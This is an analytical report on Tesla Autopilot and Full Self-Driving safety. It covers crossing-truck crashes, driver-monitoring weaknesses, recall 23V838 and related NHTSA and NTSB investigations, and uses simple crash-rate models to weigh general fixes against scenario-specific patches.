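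Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the new version would "very likely" have prevented Brown's death, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk Says Tesla’s New Autopilot Likely Would Have Prevented Death* (2016). Musk said the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and brake for it, but cautioned that perfect safety was impossible. He also said he had wanted to improve the system in 2015 but was told it could not be done without more false positives.

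Tesla's plan would have been a general fix if it had worked as described, because it was meant to handle obstacles that nobody had thought of. Tesla wrote that the car should almost always brake correctly even if a UFO landed on the freeway in zero visibility. It is not clear how much of the plan Tesla implemented. In January 2017, NHTSA recorded "several enhancements" to automatic braking and cruise control in version 8, but did not say whether the radar could yet brake the car by itself.

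### Three crossing trucks

Crashes with crossing tractor-trailers are a rough test of whether the weakness went away. Brown's death was the first of three in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under such a trailer.

| | Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Warrenton, Virginia, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 | 2023 Model Y |
| Forward sensors | Camera and radar | Cameras and radar, according to the driver's estate | Not stated, probably cameras only |
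| Speed | 74 mph, limit 65 | 69 mph, limit 55 | 70 mph, limit 45 |
| What the system detected | No record that it detected the truck | It did not consistently detect or track the truck | "Something in the roadway" |
| Braking | None | None | About a second before impact |

The evidence is clearest for Williston. The day was dry and clear, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The car's records contained no sign that the system had detected the truck "either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object". The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking never activated, although both appeared to be switched on. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

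The Delray Beach crash happened two and a half years after the radar plan was announced. The driver, Jeremy Banner, had turned on Autosteer about ten seconds before the car hit the trailer. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) reports that Tesla told the NTSB the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck "as an object or threat". Tesla also said that the collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) adds that, according to Tesla's analysis, the software did not treat the truck as a threat because Tesla had designed it for limited-access highways.

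Engineers need to improve perception if the cameras lose track of a trailer, but they need to change how the software assesses threats if it detects the trailer and disregards it because crossing traffic is outside the design. Consumer Reports' *As NTSB Again Links Death to Autopilot, Tesla Must Act Now* raised the same two possibilities soon after the crash, that Autopilot either could not detect the side of a truck or could not react safely to it.

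Changing how the software judges threats would have brought back the false-braking problem in a worse form. The stretch of road at Delray Beach had about 34 intersections and private driveways in five miles. Vehicles on such a road constantly edge forward, wait and pull out, and nearly all of them are harmless.

The 2019 Delray Beach crash also casts doubt on Musk's 2016 claim about the radar update. It does not refute the claim, because the Model 3 went on sale after Tesla announced the radar plan and may not have run the same radar software. Either Tesla had not given that car the ability to brake for a crossing trailer, as Musk had described, or the feature failed in the crash.

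Courts have disagreed about how much blame Tesla deserves. In 2023, a trial judge allowed the family to seek punitive damages, writing that one could reasonably conclude Tesla was "acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic (Fox Business, *Judge finds Elon Musk, Tesla likely knew about potentially deadly Autopilot defect*). An appeals court reversed that order. Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, described the features as "state-of-the-art" and held that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and did not exist. The ruling concerned punitive damages, which require something close to criminal negligence, and did not decide whether the perception system was good enough.

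At Warrenton, a sheriff's spokesman told the Associated Press that the car had detected an object in the road and had been sending the driver messages about it (Newsday, 2023). The brakes came on about a second before impact, but the spokesman would not say whether the driver or the car applied them. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier motorway example, a driver needs about 117 metres to stop from 70 mph, the car's speed, but only about 59 metres from 45 mph, the speed limit. A warning early enough at the limit could therefore easily come too late at 70. Even so, NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash.

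### What three crashes can establish

The table may show slow progress, from no detection in 2016 to patchy detection in 2019 and a warning in 2023. But the three entries rely on different kinds of evidence: car data that the NTSB examined, Tesla's own account, and a spokesman's description of a data recorder. They also involve three cars at three different intersections, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

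The crashes show that the crossing-truck problem persisted after Tesla's 2016 radar plan and through several generations of cars.

These crashes do not establish how often the system fails. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of times Teslas on Autopilot met a crossing truck, or at least the miles they drove on roads with cross traffic. The fleet grew greatly over this period. NHTSA's investigation of the Williston crash covered 43,781 cars, and its FSD investigation, opened in October 2024, covered an estimated 2.4 million. If miles on Autopilot grew fiftyfold between 2016 and 2023, one such death in 2016 and one in 2023 would mean that the rate per mile had fallen by 98 percent. Much of that fall could be due to chance, since a year with one death is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 deaths a year.

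The count also leaves out crossing trucks that the cars braked for and crashes that killed nobody. NHTSA published one before-and-after figure in 2017, a drop of almost 40 percent in the rate of crashes that deployed airbags after Tesla installed Autosteer. But that figure covered all the miles those cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on, and did not separate out crossing trucks.

All three crashes happened on highways that other vehicles could cross or turn onto, while Tesla's manuals said that Autopilot was meant for limited-access highways. In its Williston report, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. With that restriction, Autopilot would not have been on in any of the three crashes.

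### The move to cameras alone

In 2016, Tesla praised radar for passing easily through fog, dust, rain and snow. But in mid-2021 it began to stop using radar and rely only on cameras, an approach it calls Tesla Vision.

The switch to a camera-only system can reasonably be defended as a general fix. When a system requires the camera and the radar to agree, a weakness in either can prevent it from braking. A camera-only system has no such rule, but it also cannot use radar to filter out the camera's false alarms, so its engineers have to make the vision network much more accurate. If they succeed, the improvement should help with stopped trucks, crossing trucks and unlit cars, by day and by night. However, the system will miss any hazard that the cameras miss and the radar would have caught.

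A later change to Tesla's vision software dealt with the recognition problem more directly. The "occupancy network", which Tesla engineers presented in 2022, estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled without first identifying what fills them. It does not need to have learned that the side of a trailer belongs to a vehicle. It still needs a threshold, because steam, shadows and spray can also look solid.

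There is little evidence that these changes helped. NHTSA reviewed Tesla's move to cameras alone as part of an investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility. Its March 2026 summary describes limitations of the camera-only system. It also describes additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Because the investigation focused on glare and other poor visibility, these crashes do not show how the cameras perform on a clear day. The summary gives no crash rates from before and after the change.

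The Warrenton car was probably one of the camera-only cars. It warned the driver, which is a mildly encouraging sign about its detection, but it still crashed, and detection is only useful if it comes early enough.

NHTSA's closing report on Autopilot found crashes involving every version of Tesla's hardware in which the driver reacted late or not at all. Every version therefore still needed an attentive driver, but because the finding is about drivers, it does not show which versions perceived obstacles better.

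Track tests could provide much better evidence. In 2016, NHTSA drove a Model S and a Mercedes towards stopped and crossing targets. Repeating those tests with each major software version would show whether the cars' responses had improved, especially if the testers added vehicles and angles that Tesla had not used in training. The testers would also need to count false brakings over many miles of ordinary driving, because a car that brakes for everything can pass every track test.

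## Attempts to repair the driver's supervision

A driver who is watching the road will brake for a trailer lying across it without any training specific to trailers, so supervision is the obvious candidate for a general fix. If driver monitoring kept people more attentive, it would raise sᵢ, the driver's chance of responding in time, in every scenario, including those no engineer has thought of.

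The potential gain is large. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier motorway example, a driver can stop short of a stationary hazard only if it comes into view at least t seconds ahead, where

t = 1.5 + v/14

and v is the car's speed in metres per second. From 65 mph, t is 3.6 seconds, and five seconds is enough from any speed up to about 110 mph. An attentive driver would have had at least that long in 59 of the 109 frontal-plane crashes that NHTSA was able to time. In another 42 the driver would have had between two and five seconds, enough to avoid some of the crashes and soften the rest. Only eight crashes left less than two seconds.

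Perfect supervision could therefore have prevented at least 54 percent of these crashes, whatever the car was about to hit. The 2021 emergency-light update could have applied to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of frontal-plane crashes. But a software update can't make supervision perfect, and a real monitoring system prevents only some of the crashes that perfect supervision would.

### What the NTSB asked for in 2017

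According to the NTSB, the Model S in the 2016 Williston crash recorded 37 minutes of Autopilot use on Joshua Brown's fatal trip. Autopilot detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time and allowed him to go almost six minutes without a detected touch. A stricter United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018, required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

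The NTSB investigates accidents but can't order a company to change its product. In September 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 systems limit each system to the conditions it was built for and find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged.

Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to certain types of road, because the system already identified the road type from GPS, map data and the speed signs its camera detected. Instead, Tesla let drivers decide where to use it.

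The recommendation on sensing engagement targeted steering-wheel torque, the slight resistance by which the software detects a hand on the wheel. The NTSB argued that driving is mainly a visual task and that a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. It called torque "a poor surrogate means" of measuring engagement. Tesla relied on torque, as did models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo. An alternative was already coming to market in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which had a small infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head position.

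Tesla changed its software in September 2016, a year before the recommendations. The new version warned drivers sooner when it detected no hands on the wheel, and varied the timing by type of road. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017) reported that Tesla would evaluate the recommendations and would continue to be "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot is not fully self-driving.

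Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, had little faith in clear instructions. In a statement attached to the Williston report, he wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that owners impressed by their car may experiment to find its limits. He also disliked the usual last resort for an unresponsive driver, which is to stop the car in its lane. On a fast road, that creates a stationary vehicle with no warning signs ahead of it, and another car on Autopilot might well fail to brake for it.

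In 2020 the NTSB recommended that federal agencies develop a performance standard for driver monitoring and require such systems. It brought up standards for driver engagement again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. On its current web page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB notes that there is still no performance standard for driver monitoring and still calls steering-wheel monitoring inadequate.

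### Drivers who passed the attention test

The best evidence against Tesla's attention test comes from the first-responder crashes, where video showed that the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) has further data on eleven of the sixteen crashes. In all eleven, the car detected hands on the wheel before impact, but none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before it, when a car at 65 mph is 145 to 58 metres away.

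Nine of the eleven drivers had received no attention alert until the last minute before the crash. Four of those nine received none after they last switched Autopilot on. Elsewhere in the document, NHTSA writes that only two drivers received an alert in the last five minutes. The two statements are not quite consistent, but according to either one, most of these drivers met the attention requirements of Tesla's software until very shortly before they crashed.

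The wider crash data are consistent with this. In the 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers braked late or not at all, and NHTSA found that 78 percent steered less than a second before impact or not at all. The agency's 2022 review also had detailed logs for 43 crashes on all types of road, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. Those 37 crashes are weaker evidence than the eleven first-responder crashes, because a collision warning may have made some drivers grab the wheel.

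These numbers again leave out the drivers who braked in time, including any the test had alerted. Suppose 1,000 inattentive drivers approach a hazard. The test catches 900, who then brake, and misses the other 100, who crash. Every driver in the crash data has then passed the test, even though it caught 90% of the inattentive drivers. A useless test could also produce crash data in which nearly every driver had passed.

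The crash data show that a driver could pass Tesla's test and still fail to respond to a brightly lit scene eight seconds away, although they cannot show how often the test missed an inattentive driver. The NTSB's explanation is that what a driver's hands are doing is a poor guide to where the driver is looking. Together, the data and this explanation make a strong case that the test was faulty, though nobody outside Tesla can say how faulty it was.

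NHTSA held in 2022 that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. It thus rejected the defence that drivers are misusing the system if they don't watch the road as the manual tells them to. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency's closing summary, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. It also said that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much of the driving it would do. Other manufacturers' checks were better matched to what their systems did, and NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier.

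### Where a warning can fail

It helps to split the driver's chance of responding into parts. Let a be the chance that the driver is already attentive when the system misses a hazard, w the chance that the monitoring warns an inattentive driver early enough, and r the chance that a warned driver then recovers in time. If attentive drivers always respond in time, then:

s = a + (1 − a)wr

Suppose a is 0.9, w is 0.2 and r is 0.5 (all invented). Then s is 0.91, and the driver fails to rescue the car in 9 percent of cases. Clearer warnings that raise r from 0.5 to 0.8 reduce those failures by only 7 percent, because most inattentive drivers never receive a warning. A better test that raises w from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces them by a third. If instead the threat of a penalty makes drivers more attentive, raising a from 0.90 to 0.93, failures fall by 30 percent.

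Nine drivers received no early alerts, which suggests that w was low. If so, making the test's warnings louder or larger without changing the test itself would achieve little.

### The five parts of the 2023 remedy

NHTSA began a series of meetings with Tesla in October 2023 to raise its concerns. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, essentially every Tesla with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla about the recall, lists the remedy's five parts.

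| Part of the remedy | When it acts | Place between patch and general fix |
|---|---|---|
| Optional single-pull activation, which makes the car slow down more noticeably when the driver's steering cancels Autosteer | After an accidental override, if the driver has turned the option on | A fix to one function, for one type of crash |
| Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls off the highway | When the car approaches a traffic control | A scenario-specific patch |
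| More monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot | In the first moments of each use | Covers any hazard, but only for a short time |
| A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five strikeouts | After repeated inattention that the software has detected | A general fix, as far as the detection works |
| Larger alert text, higher on the screen | Whenever a Model 3 or Model Y shows an attention alert | A general fix with a probably small effect |

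Single-pull activation addresses the problem of drivers switching off Autosteer without noticing. A driver who leans on the wheel or makes a small correction can turn off Autosteer while cruise control stays on, so the car holds its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA found 55 such crashes in its detailed analysis, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. With single-pull activation, the same movement also cancels cruise control, and the driver can notice the change because the car slows. This is a sensible repair because it doesn't depend on the driver reading a screen. But accidental overrides account for only 111 of the 467 crashes in NHTSA's three main categories, or 24 percent.

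Tesla introduced the stricter rule near traffic controls because drivers could engage Autopilot off the highway. The NTSB had asked manufacturers in 2017 to prevent such use, but six years later Tesla still allowed it and added a reminder. The reminder also depends on a traffic light or stop sign, and a driver on a rural highway can pass dozens of farm entrances and side roads without meeting either.

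Three of the parts can be tested against past crashes. At Williston, Brown was on a through road with the right of way, at an intersection that met none of the five applicable criteria for a traffic signal in the federal manual on traffic control devices, so the rule about traffic controls probably would not have taken effect. He had turned Autosteer on about six minutes earlier, so extra monitoring just after activation would have ended long before the crash. A suspension fits his case better, because a driver whose hands are detected on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes would soon be suspended or have to change his habits.

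In the Delray Beach crash, by contrast, Jeremy Banner engaged Autosteer about ten seconds before his car hit the trailer, which is exactly the period that the extra monitoring is meant to cover. Whether a warning would have come early enough depends on how long the software waits before giving one, and that delay has changed since the recall.

The suspension looks much less promising for the drivers in the first-responder crashes. A driver gets a strike when warnings escalate or become frequent, and three strikes make a strikeout. Losing Autopilot for a week takes three or five strikeouts, or nine or fifteen strikes in total. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel and receives no alerts gets no strikes.

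NHTSA's list contains no new way of measuring attention. Two of the five listed parts make existing requirements stricter in certain places or at certain moments, and others add a penalty or larger lettering. NHTSA asked whether the remedy changed how the cabin camera is used to measure attention, so Tesla may have made such a change. If so, it may matter more than most of the listed parts.

### NHTSA's doubts in 2024

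On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) is the agency's opening summary of this recall query, RQ24009. The letter of 6 May set out the agency's concerns in more detail.

NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, of the same three types that had occurred before it. In nine, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. Six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental steering override.

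The agency's test centre in Ohio had also compared cars before and after the remedy. With the cabin camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began. This is awkward for a recall about driver attention, but the result applies mainly to drivers who cover the camera, and perhaps to older cars that never had one. The software relies on the steering wheel when the camera is covered, so the test is little guide to how a newer car behaves with the driver's face in view. The letter describes the test as preliminary and doesn't specify whether the testers tried the moments just after engagement or the approach to a traffic light, where the remedy was supposed to be stricter.

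On cars that received the remedy over the air, single-pull activation was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. A driver who doesn't realise that a small nudge can cancel Autosteer has no particular reason to look for the option. Tesla may have had a decent reason for leaving it off, since changing overnight how two million people engage Autopilot could itself cause confusion. Drivers who turned it on could also switch it off again, and NHTSA's testers were able to change the setting while driving.

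The remedy was not stable either. Tesla had already altered the sensitivity and the time window of the extra monitoring after engagement. NHTSA's letter does not state whether the change made the monitoring looser or tighter. Over-the-air updates make this easy to do, and it means that a test of the remedy in January may not describe the software running in May. (NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left separate updates for hydroplaning and turn-lane crashes out of the recall.)

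*U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes since carmaker* (Krisher, 2024) quotes Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, as saying that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". He found it hard to believe that much analysis lay behind the changes. The agency apparently wondered about this too, because it asked how Tesla had validated the design of each of the five parts with human participants and whether it had predicted a percentage reduction in crashes for each.

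### Why 20 crashes do not give an effect size

A quick comparison suggests that the recall reduced these crashes, though the 20 crashes could be read as proof that it failed. NHTSA's supplemental analysis had found 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or 18 a month. At that rate, there would have been about 80 in the roughly four and a half months between the recall filing and the opening of the query. Twenty would then be a drop of about three-quarters.

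Neither reading holds up. The cars didn't all receive the remedy on the first day, some crashes take months to come to the agency's attention, and the 20 came from a preliminary count. Above all, both readings lack the number of miles driven. If c₀ and m₀ are the crashes and Autopilot miles before the remedy, and c₁ and m₁ the same for cars with the remedy, the reduction in the crash rate is:

reduction = 1 − (c₁/m₁) / (c₀/m₀)

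Suppose the old rate was one crash per 10 million miles on Autopilot (an invented figure). If the repaired cars had driven 400 million miles on Autopilot, we would expect 40 crashes at the old rate, so 20 would mean the rate had halved. Over 200 million miles, 20 crashes would mean the rate was unchanged, and over 100 million, that it had doubled.

Chance adds further uncertainty. A count of 20 crashes is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31 over the same period. Even if we knew that the old rate predicted exactly 20 crashes, the data would fit anything from a 40 percent fall in the crash rate to a 55 percent rise.

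The mix of crashes is inconclusive. Of the 467 earlier crashes, 45 percent were frontal-plane, 31 percent happened on slippery roads and 24 percent followed an accidental override. For the 20 later crashes, the shares were 45, 30 and 25 percent, which might suggest that the remedy helped with no type more than another. But in the most recent year of the earlier data, only 31 percent of crashes were frontal-plane. Compared with that year, the later crashes look tilted towards the type that attentive drivers should prevent, though with only 20 crashes the difference could easily be luck.

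NHTSA's opening summary lists no injuries in the 20 crashes. This is weak evidence of improvement, because only 32 of the 467 earlier crashes involved injuries. At that rate, a group of 20 would include no injury crash about a quarter of the time.

In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage data it lacked. It requested weekly mileage since the recall in three groups: Autopilot with the remedy, Autopilot without it, and driving without Autopilot. For the period before the recall, it requested monthly figures from January 2021. With these figures and a consistent crash count, NHTSA could calculate the reduction directly.

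It would still need a careful choice of comparison. Cars that received the remedy late may be older, or may belong to people who drive less, so the cars without it are not a fair control group. Stricter monitoring might also annoy some drivers into using Autopilot less. Crashes on Autopilot would then fall because people used it for fewer miles, even though they watched the road no better. That could improve or reduce safety, depending on how well those people drive without Autopilot.

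### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers learn what makes a reminder stop. If nudging the wheel stops the flashing, a driver who wants to read a message learns to nudge the wheel. That driver can respond to every prompt immediately and avoid escalating warnings and strikes without looking at the road any more than before.

This makes the number of warnings a poor measure of success. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings with and without the remedy. If the count falls, drivers may be paying more attention or may have become better at satisfying the test. Records of where drivers looked and how quickly they reacted when the car in front braked unexpectedly would help distinguish the two.

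Cameras make the test harder to pass without watching the road, since keeping one's eyes forward for an hour is harder than nudging a wheel. But they don't remove the problem. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher that a driver can have both head and eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away". Her research found that once a system takes over the steering, the brain has little left to do, and many drivers stop paying attention.

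The NTSB distinguishes between drivers who misuse a system on purpose and those whose minds wander unintentionally. A week's suspension may deter someone who watches films at the wheel, but it helps much less with a conscientious driver who has stared at an empty motorway for an hour, because that driver isn't choosing to be inattentive. Decades of research in other industries have found that people monitor automation poorly, and the same is probably true of driving.

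Drivers could also come to rely on the monitoring itself. If the car reliably warns them when they look away for too long, they may start to assume that looking away is acceptable until it does. In the formula, a would fall as w rises. Using the invented figures from before, raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 increases s from 0.91 to 0.94, but the whole gain disappears if a drops from 0.90 to 0.85. The crash data don't show whether this happens with Teslas, but the possibility is a reason to measure how people drive after months with a new monitoring system as well as in their first week.

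These limits weaken the case for supervision as the only general fix, but even imperfect monitoring could prevent more crashes than a patch for one kind of obstacle. If monitoring prevented only one in five of the frontal-plane crashes that left the driver at least five seconds to react, it would prevent about 11 percent of all the crashes that NHTSA could time. A flawless emergency-light update would prevent slightly fewer, even on a generous estimate of its reach.

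The road restriction that the NTSB proposed in 2017 avoids most of these difficulties, because a driver cannot learn to satisfy the monitoring checks of a system that won't switch on. It would not have prevented the first-responder crashes, all of which happened on controlled-access highways, so better monitoring would still have been necessary.

### Where the recall query stands

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had delivered the remedy to 1,821,966 cars (90 percent) by the first quarterly report in spring 2024 and to 2,007,492 (98.8 percent) by the end of 2025. Few recalls that require a workshop visit come close to that rate. But a car counts as remedied even if its owner has never turned on single-pull activation, so the figure overstates how many cars have the whole remedy working.

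NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion on whether the remedy prevents crashes. The agency gave Tesla until 1 July 2024 to answer its letter. When NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD and red lights in October 2025, CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* still listed Autopilot among the Tesla systems under investigation. Safety experts told Krisher that the agency could seek further remedies, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or force the company to disable it until it is fixed.

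Even a clear answer would cover only part of the fleet's driving, because the letter's definition of the system under review excludes FSD, although the letter includes a question about which cars have ever had it. FSD does more of the driving than Autopilot and works on more kinds of road, so drivers have more reason to trust it and more kinds of hazard to watch for. NHTSA's principle is that a more permissive system needs stronger monitoring, so checks that proved adequate for Autopilot might still be too weak for FSD.

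## Later repairs compared: glare, one intersection, parking gates and school buses

FSD relies on the driver to take over when its camera images are too poor to drive by, but the driver can't directly see those images. Low sun that is only a nuisance to a person may white out part of the image the software uses.

### Glare and fog

Tesla's cars therefore have a degradation detection system, software that checks whether the camera images are still usable and warns the driver if they aren't. Tesla introduced the system in 2021, when it began moving to cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact.

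The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day Tesla began developing an update to the detection system. It later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. NHTSA had asked for the same kind of analysis of the emergency-light update in 2021. The results for this update are public.

The update could have prevented at most three of the nine crashes, because a warning does not prevent a crash if the driver fails to recover in time. Nine crashes are also a small sample, and three out of nine is compatible with a true share of about 7 to 70 percent. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labels had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may be more of them.

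The update changes the warning but not how the car perceives obstacles. In one way that makes it broader than the emergency-light update, since a fog warning is useful whatever the fog is hiding. But the warning has to come early. Suppose fog limits sight to 60 metres. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, a driver can stop within that distance only from about 45 mph or less. A driver doing 65 mph who gets the alert as a stopped truck appears will still hit it at about 55 mph. To avoid the crash, that driver would have needed the alert on entering the fog and would have had to slow down then.

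Tesla also changed the same warning in a 2024 update, which turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026. Tesla may have had a good reason, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. But a quieter alert could cancel the benefit of a better detector. Suppose the detector doubles the share of drivers who get a warning in time, from 30 to 60 percent, and the quieter alert halves the share of warned drivers who respond, from 60 to 30 percent. The share of all drivers who get a warning in time and respond to it would stay at 18 percent.

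The agency also asked about two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requested the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust, the threshold Tesla had set, and the number of correct and false detections that resulted. These figures would help show whether the detector can handle poor visibility in general or mainly the conditions in crashes Tesla already knew about.

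Tesla has also announced a repair to perception, saying on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If that is true, the repair is more general than a better warning, because it raises pᵢ, the system's chance of responding in time, for every obstacle in glare. It is less likely to help in thick fog or dust, which block much of the light from a distant vehicle before it reaches the camera. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when the updated system had reached customers or which cars had it.

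In the July letter, NHTSA also quoted fifteen public statements about FSD and asked Tesla whether they were accurate. Tesla had written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk had written that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over in fog and may take a yellow alert less seriously.

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the letter. The agency does not appear to have announced any step since then.

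### One intersection in Maryland

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In most, a car entered an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In some of the red-light cases, the car seems to have stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red.

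Driving through a red light differs from missing a stopped truck because the car creates the hazard itself. In the crash-rate formula, a repair would therefore lower hᵢ, the number of hazards. The driver's job is also harder, because an attentive driver can often see a stopped truck several seconds ahead but may have no sign that the car is about to pull out. The agency is examining whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision".

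Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which the agency learned partly by working with the state's transportation authority and police. The agency understands that Tesla has since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but it does not describe the action.

NHTSA had about 25 reports of red-light violations. If they had been spread at random across, say, 300,000 junctions with traffic lights, the chance of any two sharing a junction would have been about 0.1 percent. The reports are not random, since an owner may pass the same lights every day and the police in one place may be more alert. Even so, the cluster makes it likely that something about the Joppa junction triggered the fault, perhaps its layout, the position of its lights or an error in the car's map.

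If the map was wrong, correcting it may have solved the whole problem. But if the software misjudged which light applied to its lane, it will probably make the same mistake at other junctions with a similar layout, and a change confined to Joppa won't prevent that. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for the map version in use at each incident and, for the crashes, whether what the car perceived conflicted with the map. The answers could distinguish between the two explanations.

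Engineers can learn even from a repair made for a single junction. If the failure recurs there, they can compare the old and new software by driving each through the junction many times. They can then test the new software at other junctions with a similar layout to see whether the repair works there too.

By 3 December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports, 80 in all and 22 more than eight weeks earlier. Complaints from the public made up 18 of the 22, and news of an investigation encourages owners to report incidents, including old ones. People may also have been using FSD more. The increase therefore does not show that FSD had started to break the law more often. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on FSD each month, which would allow it to calculate a rate. The increase is also not evidence against the Joppa repair, unless some of the new reports came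 from Joppa.

### Parking gates and snow

Actually Smart Summon moves a parked Tesla a short distance while its user controls it from a phone. It is also a Level 2 system, although the user supervising it need not be in the car. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. The app did not give users a full view around the car, so they could not always tell when it was about to hit something.

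Tesla released six updates in 2025. The table below gives Tesla's stated reasons for them, from a list that NHTSA placed in the investigation's public file.

| Update | Released | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW-578998 | 15 January | Turns off a supplementary camera-blockage detector near closed garage doors, indoors and in tunnels | Other blockage detectors are more accurate in these scenes |
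| SW-579185 | 15 January | The same | The same |
| SW-578752 | 20 January | Makes visibility checks on the front camera stricter | Fewer missed blockages from snow or condensation |
| SW-580322 | 30 January | The same | The same |
| SW-578839 | 6 February | Installs a new occupancy network | Better detection in general, most noticeably of moving gates |
| SW-580514 | 11 September or 20 November | Makes the car respond to gates found by a separate object-detection network | Better ability to take gates into account |

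The last update has two dates because the documents disagree. Tesla's list shows when each update became available for existing cars and when it went into new ones. The dates in the agency's closing summary match those for existing cars for the first five updates, but the summary's date for the sixth, 20 November, is the one for new cars. Owners therefore probably began receiving the sixth update in September.

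Four of the six updates are scenario-specific patches to how the car detects blocked cameras. NHTSA identified blocked cameras in only two crashes, both in snowy parking lots. Two of the patches make the car less likely to classify a camera as blocked when it faces a closed garage door, which fills the image with a plain surface and may look much like a covered lens. The other two make the car more likely to classify a camera as blocked when there is snow or condensation.

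The occupancy network is much more general, because a better model of which space is filled could help with gates, parked cars and bollards. Yet about seven months later Tesla added gate detections from a second network, which suggests that the first still had trouble with gates. A gate arm may be too thin to register reliably. This order seems sensible, because engineers who improve the general model first can see which cases still need a patch, and there may be fewer of them.

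None of the six updates gives users a fuller view in the app, even though the limited view had left them unable to judge whether a crash was imminent.

The agency closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were minor and rare, occurring in a fraction of 1 percent of millions of sessions. It reported that owners of the affected cars had received all six updates, but gave no crash rates from before and after them. It also stated that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists. NHTSA had good reason to move on to more dangerous problems, but its decision is not evidence that the updates worked.

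### Two updates outside the 2023 recall

Tesla also released two updates for more dangerous situations on fast roads, but left both out of recall 23V838. In its 2024 letter about the recall, NHTSA described one as intended to reduce hydroplaning crashes and the other "High Speed Captive Turn Lane Collisions". Traffic in a captive turn lane has to turn, so a car that only keeps to its lane can reach the turn at highway speed.

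A car hydroplanes when its tyres ride up on a film of water and lose their grip. Supervision helps less here than with a stopped truck, because even an attentive driver can do little once the car is sliding. The car needs to slow down earlier, as the rain gets heavier. Software could do that automatically, or could prevent drivers from turning it on in heavy rain. The agency does not explain in its letter which approach Tesla took, if either.

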